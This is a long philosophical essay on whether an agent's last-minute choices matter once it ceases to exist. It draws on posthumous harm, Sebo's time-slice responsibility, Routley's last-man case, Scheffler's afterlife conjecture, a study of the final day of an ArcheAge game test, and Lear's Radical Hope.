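George Pitcher proposes an account of posthumous harm in which later events don't change the past. If someone slanders you after your death, he says, it was already true while you were alive that your reputation would be damaged. Your desire for a good name was going to be thwarted, so you were worse off while you had that desire. In the same way, the one-minute agent would be worse off during its minute because the passer-by was going to throw the letter away. Velleman objects that we think of how well someone is doing now as a fact about the present. Pitcher's view does have the odd result that the agent could be doing badly and no one could tell until later.

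The agent can reasonably ask for the promise whoever is right, because it wants its friend to have the letter and the promise makes that more likely. It doesn't have to believe that it will suffer if she breaks her word.

Suppose instead that years ago the agent promised a friend, now dead, that it would never leave anyone trapped, and nobody else knows about the promise. If the only reason to keep promises were that people will trust you in future, the agent could ignore this one. Most of us would think the promise still counts for something, though people who deny that we can wrong the dead will have to explain this another way. Even without the promise, the stranger's need would be reason enough to help.

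The third example is an act of cruelty. In its last second, the agent lies to the stranger, shouting that his brother is dead, and the stranger grieves for a month before he learns the truth. The agent gets a moment of malicious amusement, and no one can ever punish it or make it feel ashamed.

If only an agent's own future gave it reasons, this agent would have had no reason to keep quiet. That is very hard to believe, harder than the corresponding claim about the rescue. A sceptic might call the rescue generous but optional, and say that an agent with a minute left may as well enjoy that minute. Few people would say that a dying man may as well torment someone. The sceptic could reply that the month of grief matters to the stranger but not to the agent. That may be true in the sense that the agent doesn't care about it. But then the premise is only about what this agent happens to care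 about, and it doesn't support the claim that the agent's choice doesn't matter.

### Blaming someone who is gone

By the time the stranger learns the truth, there is no one to reproach. It might seem that blame no longer makes sense.

In *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, Sebo asks what would follow if each person became a new agent every few seconds. He compares a person to the United States, where each presidential administration has four to eight years to do what it wants. Each of your temporal selves has something like four to eight seconds. Only the self that performs an action is directly to blame for it, but Sebo thinks other selves can be responsible in several weaker ways, just as different people can.

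| Kind of responsibility | One of Sebo's examples | Who might have it for the agent's lie |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct blame** | Someone who shoots a person | The self that shouted it |
| **Complicity** | A member of a team of assassins | Earlier selves that helped to plan it |
| **Indirect responsibility** | Someone who hands a gun to a likely killer | Earlier selves that should have seen it coming |
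| **Criticizability** | A drunk driver who gets home safely, but whose identical twin kills a child | Earlier selves that were just as malicious |
| **Liability** | Someone who inherits money from the drug trade | Possibly someone who benefits from the lie |

In one of Sebo's cases, a devoted husband goes to Las Vegas, discovers a side of himself he didn't know about, and has an affair. He comes home, confesses and promises to make up for it. Sebo thinks that the self who confesses isn't to blame for the affair, which it neither planned nor could have foreseen. But it shares many of the character traits that led to the affair, and it owes his wife an apology, so it can't just say that someone else did it.

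If Sebo is right, the self that deserves direct blame is nearly always gone before anyone can blame it. The self that told the lie would be gone even if the agent lived to be ninety, because the stranger would need a few seconds to take in what he had heard. The one-minute agent is unusual only because it has no later selves to apologise or put things right.

Sebo argues that the theory explains our judgments about responsibility at least as well as more traditional theories do, but he doesn't claim to have proved that agents are this short-lived. On a traditional theory, the whole person is to blame for the lie, and that person is gone.

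On either theory, being to blame is different from receiving blame. The agent is to blame because of what it did and why, and nothing that happens afterwards can change this. Receiving blame means hearing a reproach, and perhaps answering it, which the agent can do only while it exists. If the agent had told the lie at the fiftieth second instead of the last, a passer-by who heard it would have had about ten seconds to reproach the agent.

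Once the agent is gone, blame loses some of its purposes, because nobody can get an apology from the agent or teach it to behave better. But the stranger can still resent what it did to him, and his resentment would be accurate. His friends can agree that it was a vile thing to do, which may comfort him and discourage others from doing the same. People often blame the dead, even though they seem to know that the dead can't hear them.

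### The last man

In all of these cases, someone is left to whom the choice can matter. In 1973, Richard Routley devised an example in which no human being is left. Lamb (2018) quotes and examines it in *The Last Man*. The last survivor of the collapse of the world system sets about destroying every living thing he can, animal or plant, perhaps painlessly. Routley thinks this is wrong.

Routley was attacking a principle he considered central to Western ethics, that you may do as you wish as long as you don't harm others and aren't likely to harm yourself irreparably. The last man has no other people to harm and needn't harm himself, so if he does wrong, the principle is false. John Passmore argued around the same time that conventional morality could condemn pollution and the destruction of ecosystems because they injure present and future people, but that argument doesn't apply to the last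 man.

Lamb points out that the destruction might even come after the man's death, for example if he leaves a device running. Then no human being, including him, could lose anything useful through the destruction. Like the one-minute agent with a slow door, he would be gone before his choice had its main effect.

The example doesn't show that trees have rights. H. J. McCloskey, whom Lamb quotes, thought that even the last person in the universe could have a duty to preserve a great painting, but that this duty wouldn't be owed to the painting. Lamb also notes that the example by itself doesn't commit anyone to a particular theory of why living things are valuable.

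We might mean two things by saying that a choice matters. A choice matters *to someone* if it makes things better or worse for them, or if they care about the result. It might also simply matter, because the world is better if it goes one way, whether or not that makes any difference to anyone. The last man's choice may matter in the second way even if it matters to no other person.

The animals complicate the example. A deer that dies painlessly still loses the rest of its life, so the killing arguably matters to the deer. A clearer example would have the last man spare the animals and destroy only plants that no animal will ever need.

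G. E. Moore had proposed an even cleaner test in 1903. He compared the most beautiful world imaginable with one that is just a heap of filth, assuming that no human being could ever see either. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we should help to produce it if we could.

Moore was replying to Sidgwick, who thought nothing was good except in relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling. Sidgwick said nobody would think it rational to try to produce beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. Moore later adopted a similar view. By 1912 he thought nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling, and in 1942 he said no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having some experience.

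On this view, something can matter only if it matters to someone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* describes a narrower view, anthropocentric ethics, which holds that we have duties to respect the environment for the sake of human wellbeing. On that narrower view, the last man has no such duty once human wellbeing is no longer at stake.

People who take this side still have to explain why so many of us recoil from what he does. One explanation is that we can't picture the ruined forest without imagining ourselves looking at it, so we add the spectator that the example was supposed to leave out. Another is that we are judging the man, since someone who burns down a forest for fun has an ugly character even if the loss matters to nobody. But the man's character wouldn't explain why someone would think the act is just as wrong when he does it calmly, because he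 likes things tidy.

Routley considered a compromise that would forbid wiping out a species, along with any act that would harm other people if they were placed in the environment. He thought it "none too adequate", and one can see why. The rule might protect forests, since a person placed in the last man's world might miss them. But she would be safer with fewer wolves, so the last man would apparently be free to kill most of them as long as the species survived.

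Suppose, finally, that no stranger is trapped, and that the right switch puts out a fire on an island of ancient trees. No animals live there, and nobody will ever visit it or find out what happened to it. On Moore's 1903 view, the one-minute agent has a reason to give up its pleasure for the trees. On his 1942 view, it has such a reason only if it cares about them, and even then saving them would do no good in itself. The same disagreement would arise for a botanist with fifty years to live if she had to choose between the switches.

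## Whether an act keeps its point when nothing comes after it

The world continues after the one-minute agent is gone. The stranger walks out into a town full of people, and the trees on the island keep growing. A sceptic might say that the agent's last act has a point only because of this, and would be pointless if the world were about to end too. Samuel Scheffler's work on the end of humanity helps to test this claim. His cases reverse the agent's situation, since a person lives out a full life and humanity ends soon afterwards.

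### Two ways for humanity to end

Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. In its doomsday case, you know that you will die peacefully in old age and that thirty days later an asteroid will destroy the earth and everyone on it. In a newspaper article, Scheffler (2014) describes how he thinks this knowledge would affect people. A cancer researcher would be less motivated, because a cure was already unlikely in her lifetime and would now help people for a month at most. An engineer who protects bridges against earthquakes and a carpenter who builds things to last would have similar doubts. Novelists might stop writing, and many people might decide not to have children.

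Part of the horror is that the asteroid kills the people you love. To remove that factor, Scheffler takes a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early, but no one will replace those who die. Scheffler expects the same activities to seem pointless, and thinks that even music, food and time with friends might become less fulfilling.

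In his "afterlife conjecture", Scheffler predicts that people would lose confidence in the value of "many sorts of activities". Altshuler (2020) explains in *The Significance of Future Generations* that Scheffler also expects them to stop seeing reasons for many of their usual pursuits and to become emotionally detached from them. Scheffler allows that some activities would keep their value, and much of his disagreement with his critics is about how many.

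Scheffler thinks this loss of confidence would be justified. Mark Johnston, who reviewed Scheffler's book for Boston Review, quotes his argument, which uses a thought experiment. Your activities have stopped mattering to you because humanity is about to end, and a powerful being offers either to give humanity its future back or to give you a drug that makes you falsely believe it has one. Scheffler expects you to think the drug would only make your activities *seem* to matter.

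Most people would probably prefer the first offer, but there are other explanations. Restoring the future gives many people the chance to live, and few of us like being deceived. Someone who thought a string quartet was just as worthwhile without a future could still refuse the drug.

### Is one's own death easier to accept?

Most people know that they and everyone they love will die, and they still think their work and hobbies are worth doing. Scheffler expects that they would lose that confidence if they learned that no new people would come into existence. He concludes that, in one respect, the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

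This seems to help the one-minute agent, which faces its own end but not humanity's. But Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, objects that Scheffler compares death at some later date with imminent extinction. News of one's own impending death does undermine many projects, because people choose them with a rough idea of how much time they have. People also allow for being mortal, often by taking up work that others can continue. A fair comparison would involve immortals who are recording the death of every star and suddenly learn that they will die too. Their projects would probably collapse.

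The one-minute agent has had this kind of bad news. If it was halfway through learning Greek, it will never read Homer. So the asymmetry supports only the claim that a project can keep its point even though the person working on it won't see the result, as often happens in cancer research. It doesn't show that an agent's projects survive the discovery that its end is near.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, finds a different mistake. In the infertile world, the people now alive will die and nobody will replace them, so the catastrophe may lie in the combination. Hiller compares this with a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Suppose having both kinds of fruit is worth 110, having only one kind is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0, because the traveller dies. If the apples go bad first, the value falls by 10, and if the oranges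 then go bad too, it falls by another 100. The oranges look ten times as valuable as the apples, but the apples would have looked more valuable if the oranges had gone bad first. Since we are mortal, we are like a traveller who has already lost the apples, so the disaster of losing future generations as well doesn't show that they matter more to us than we do.

Johnston adds that something can be necessary for everything we value without being what we value most. Nobody would have valued anything without the Big Bang, but it would be absurd to say that it matters more to us than our children do.

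### What different activities need

An activity can depend on the future in several ways, most clearly when it needs a later result. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *Scheffler’s “The Afterlife”* mentions projects that may succeed only in the distant future and projects that mainly benefit large numbers of people over a long time.

Other activities, such as Altshuler's examples of rabbinical study, Cajun cooking and brewing beer, need a tradition that continues. A brewer may start because she likes beer, but after some years she will probably want other people to keep the craft going. Scheffler thinks traditions also change how people see the time after their death. If others will carry on what they cared about, the future seems more like a party they had to leave early than a gathering of strangers.

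Other activities are complete at each moment, and Ferrero counts walking among them. For example, someone who has listened to half a song has already listened to music.

The table compares the one-minute agent's situation with the doomsday case.

| What the activity needs | Example | The agent vanishes in a minute, but humanity goes on | The agent has a long life, but humanity ends soon afterwards |
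|---|---|---|---|
| **A later result** | Writing down a clue to a cancer cure | Worth doing if someone will find the note | Nearly pointless if the cure is decades away |
| **A continuing tradition** | Teaching a passer-by an old tune | Worth doing if the passer-by will remember it | Disputed |
| **Nothing later** | Listening to music | Worth doing | Worth doing, though perhaps with less enjoyment |

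The example of the tune is disputed because people can enjoy it now even if nobody will play it in a century. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman imagines Alice, an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody may photograph or discuss it. While carving it, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much. Timmerman thinks Alice would be mistaken to consider it less worth making because the tradition of sculpture will die out, though he admits that reasonable people disagree.

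The philosopher Harry Frankfurt also thinks that making a marvellous painting or writing a quartet could satisfy an artist who had no future audience. Altshuler replies by imagining Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink soon after his death, and doubts that he would bother to write his response to Scheffler there. But Frankfurt would have no living readers on the island either, so the example may only show that writers want somebody to read them. Alice is a better test because she has an audience.

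Simone de Beauvoir, whose early work Altshuler compares with Scheffler's, made the more sweeping claim that any project stays meaningful only if others can take it up. She thought that whatever we achieve is only a "point of departure" that others can build on or ignore. Her claim is plausible for bridges and books, but hard to believe about things we do only for enjoyment, such as humming.

### How much would still be worth doing

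Susan Wolf disputes the premise that people without successors would have too little left to live for. According to Timmerman, she thinks they might recognize that "they are all in this together" and feel solidarity with people they would otherwise never have known. They would still want to help those close to them. Scheffler is less hopeful about relationships, because we value them partly for their place in a good life, and we might lose our idea of a good life if we learned that no one would come after us.

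James's novel can't settle this, since she decided how her characters would react. She also gave them practical reasons to be miserable. Hiller points out that they hoard goods because no younger people will be there to look after them in old age. The film of the novel ends with the birth of a child, but the factions keep fighting.

J. D. Gray argues that the infertility case, which is supposed to show that value depends on future generations, supports the opposite conclusion. The people in it might come to value different things, but they could still live meaningful lives. For example, working on a problem you don't expect to solve can be a good use of your mind. The last people might be lonely, but that would show only that people need someone to talk to. Scheffler can't drop the case, because he needs it to answer the objection that doomsday upsets us only because it would kill people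 we love.

Johnston mainly argues against the idea that our lives can have value only if later lives do. He thinks it is hard to accept Scheffler's reasoning without accepting this idea too, because a future in which people did nothing but take part in reality shows would be as demoralizing as no future at all. But some generation will be the last. If its members' lives have no value because nobody follows them, then their parents' lives have no value either, and so on back to the first human beings. Unless humanity went on forever, Johnston argues, this idea would make the value of our lives like a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

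The argument works only if a generation gets all of its value from the next one. The last generation would then have no value, and neither would any generation before it. Suppose instead that each generation gets 60 units of value from things that need no future, such as meals and friendships, plus 40% of the value of the next generation's lives. The last generation has 60, its parents have 60 + 24 = 84, and its grandparents have 60 + 33.6 = 93.6. Earlier generations approach 100. The last generation does worse, as Scheffler would expect, but its lives are far from worthless.

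Johnston thinks human life contains self-standing goods. On his view, joy is a proper response to eating, talking with friends or playing games, whatever happens later. Scheffler can partly agree, because his conjecture is about many activities rather than all.

The same reasoning applies to a single life. If each minute had a point only because of a later minute in the same life, the last minute would have none, and neither would any of the others. So if nothing outside a life could give it a point, at least one minute would need a point of its own for any minute to have one. The last minute could be one of those, especially if the agent spends it enjoying itself.

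Timmerman grants that cancer research would lose value in Scheffler's cases, but he denies that people's lives would therefore have to be worse overall. Most jobs mainly help people who are already alive, and a cancer researcher could switch to fighting extreme poverty, which he thinks might do more good than her small contribution to a distant cure. He compares her to a family who study art for years before a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They are right to be upset, but they go on bicycle tours instead and have a better holiday than the one they planned.

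The fire benefits the family only because they would otherwise have chosen the worse holiday. Someone already fighting poverty might have nothing better to switch to, though she would have lost less.

Timmerman limits his claim to people with many years left. He says anyone who heard the news just before dying would have no time for new projects. The one-minute agent can't retrain, but it can give up learning Greek and free a stranger instead, which would probably do more good.

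### The last day of an online game

Nobody can run Scheffler's cases as experiments. Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, looked for evidence in *ArcheAge*, an online fantasy game in which players fight, trade, farm and build houses together. Before the game's release, its developer ran a test with a limited number of players for about eleven weeks, from December 2011 to February 2012, then deleted all their characters and property. The logs contain some 275 million records of what 81,174 players did.

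The researchers measured how often players did various things each week, how much of their money they spent, and how happy the words in their public chat were, on a scale from 1 to 9. They also counted how often players killed characters of their own race, which the game treats as murder. Then they compared each player's last day with their earlier days, looking for activities that were more than two standard deviations above or below average (a bigger difference than usual day-to-day variation). They included both players who stayed until the end and players who had quit earlier, but left out anyone who had logged in on fewer than five days. About 41% of the remaining 22,945 players did something unusually often or rarely on their last day.

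There was no general breakdown of order. Murders became more common relative to permitted killings in the last third of the test, but only 334 players committed one in the final two weeks. Chat in the social channels didn't become less happy. Spending stayed fairly steady, although the researchers had expected players to spend their money as the end approached.

On the last day, the remaining players sent more messages, formed more groups and exchanged more items. They did much less to improve their characters, accepting and completing fewer quests and gaining fewer levels. Kang and colleagues think this decline contradicts a saying they attribute to Martin Luther, that he would plant his apple tree even if he knew the world would end tomorrow.

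The players who quit early also stopped improving their characters on their last day, although the game was going to continue without them. So players may stop because they are leaving, whether or not the world is ending. The two groups differed more in how they treated other people. Killing other players ranked sixth among the activities that rose for those who quit, but 48th for those who stayed. A shared ending may make people kinder, or the players who quit may just have been fed up with the game.

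Gaining levels is also an odd substitute for planting a tree. As the researchers note, players usually do it for what it will bring them later, not because they enjoy it. So the activities that lost their appeal were mostly ones that need a later result, while spending time with other players became more popular. This fits Scheffler's examples of cancer research and bridge safety, but it doesn't support his suggestion that people would also enjoy their friends less.

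A game is weak evidence about real endings. Nobody died when the test ended, and the players still had their jobs, families and other games. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences were virtual, though they point out that players invest a lot of time in their characters. They also acknowledge that some players may have been used to losing everything, because there had been three earlier tests. A player's last session may also have been short, and someone who logs in for twenty minutes will complete fewer quests whatever she thinks about the ending.

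### Whether a difference has to be permanent

Even if humanity lasts for millions of years, it will end eventually. Frugé's *Permanent Value* discusses "temporal nihilism", the view that our lives won't matter after we die. In its usual form, the view is that our lives don't matter because nothing we do makes a permanent difference. Meghan Sullivan, who rejects this view, sets out the argument for it roughly as follows.

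1. An activity is meaningful now only if its effects last forever.
2. None of our activities has effects that last forever.
3. So none of our activities is meaningful now.

According to physics, the universe will probably run down until no trace of us is left, so nothing we do is likely to make a permanent difference. Thomas Nagel argues that whether something matters now doesn't depend on whether it will matter later. If nothing we do now will matter in a million years, he says, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions will have stopped mattering.

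A nihilist could object that people act for the sake of the future, so the past and the future aren't alike. Nagel has another reply that avoids this problem. If it isn't enough that our actions matter now, it is hard to see how their mattering in a million years would help, since we could raise the same doubt then. The philosopher Robert Nozick also doubted that permanence in itself could give anything value. The rescue seems to support them both, since the stranger's freedom will last fifty years at most, and it would be odd to tell him that this makes it meaningless.

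### Whether value for a person ends at death

Frugé thinks another form of temporal nihilism is harder to answer. On this view, your life is good for you while you are alive, but once you are dead, nothing is good for you, including your past life. Frugé compares wellbeing to savings. When you deposit banknotes, their value stays in your account after the notes are gone. Similarly, an achievement can go on counting in your favour for years. On this form of nihilism, you lose all of that accumulated wellbeing when you die.

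The nihilist can argue that things are good for us only while we care about them. In one of Frugé's cases, a five-year-old sets a goal of riding a rollercoaster on their fiftieth birthday. At fifty they have no great wish to ride it, but do so to please their younger self. By seventy they have forgotten the goal and don't care about rollercoasters, so on this view the ride is no longer good for them. Since the dead don't care about anything, the nihilist concludes that nothing is good for them.

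Frugé answers that having a concern is different from actively feeling it. He imagines Anima, who spends her life saving species from extinction. After a fatal accident, doctors freeze her body and revive her a thousand years later. Other people deliberately wipe out species before she dies, while she is dead and after she is revived. Frugé thinks this is bad for her throughout, even while she is dead, because she hasn't abandoned her project.

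He then supposes that a machine scatters Anima's atoms and breaks down before it can put them back together. She never returns, but he thinks the extinctions are still bad for her. This step is less convincing. If she is going to return, the extinctions threaten a project that she will take up again, but once her return is impossible, someone who already doubts that we can harm the dead has little reason to agree.

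Frugé also has to explain who has this wellbeing if the person no longer exists. He tentatively suggests that she does exist, as an abstract object without thoughts or feelings. Many people will find that harder to believe than the nihilism it is meant to refute. It would also mean that the one-minute agent doesn't entirely cease to exist. But on Frugé's view, the agent would have an advantage over a rescuer with decades to live, because it vanishes while it still cares about the stranger. It can never abandon that concern, so the rescue will be good for it forever.

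The agent doesn't need to settle any of this before it chooses. If this form of nihilism is true, neither the pleasure nor the rescue will be good for the agent once its minute is over, which gives it no reason to prefer either switch. The pleasure is still good for the agent during the minute, and the rescue is good for the stranger for the rest of his life.

### When a people survives and its way of life doesn't

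Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) describes people who had a future but lost much of what had given their actions a point. The Crow, a Native American people of the northern plains, lived by hunting buffalo and fought the Sioux and other peoples over hunting grounds. By the mid-1880s the buffalo were nearly gone and the Crow had moved to a reservation, where the United States government barred them from fighting other tribes. Their chief, Plenty Coups, later told a white writer that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and added, "After this nothing happened."

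A great deal did happen. Plenty Coups took up farming and travelled to Washington to defend Crow land. Lear asks what would have to be true for Plenty Coups's remark to be more than an expression of sadness. One of his examples is the coup-stick, which a Crow warrior could plant in the ground during a battle to show that he would not retreat from that spot. On the reservation, a man could still push the stick into the ground, but this would no longer count as planting a coup-stick, because there was no battle in which he could refuse to retreat. Lear thinks that even cooking a meal had changed, because it had been part of preparing to hunt or fight.

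The claim is most convincing for acts that depend on a shared practice, as checkmate depends on chess. It is less convincing for cooking, since a meal feeds a hungry child whether or not anyone is going to war. But if Lear is right about the coup-stick, acts that depend on a shared practice can lose their point even when the agent and its people survive. The young men on the reservation had decades ahead of them but couldn't do what their fathers had done in a few seconds. The one-minute agent has almost no time, but in its world opening a door for a trapped stranger still counts as a rescue.

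Plenty Coups believed that the Crow would find a new way to live well, though he couldn't yet say what it would be like. Lear calls this "radical hope" because it was hope for a good that the Crow did not yet have the concepts to understand. Plenty Coups could have this hope without expecting to see that life himself, and someone with a minute left could have the same hope for the people she leaves behind.
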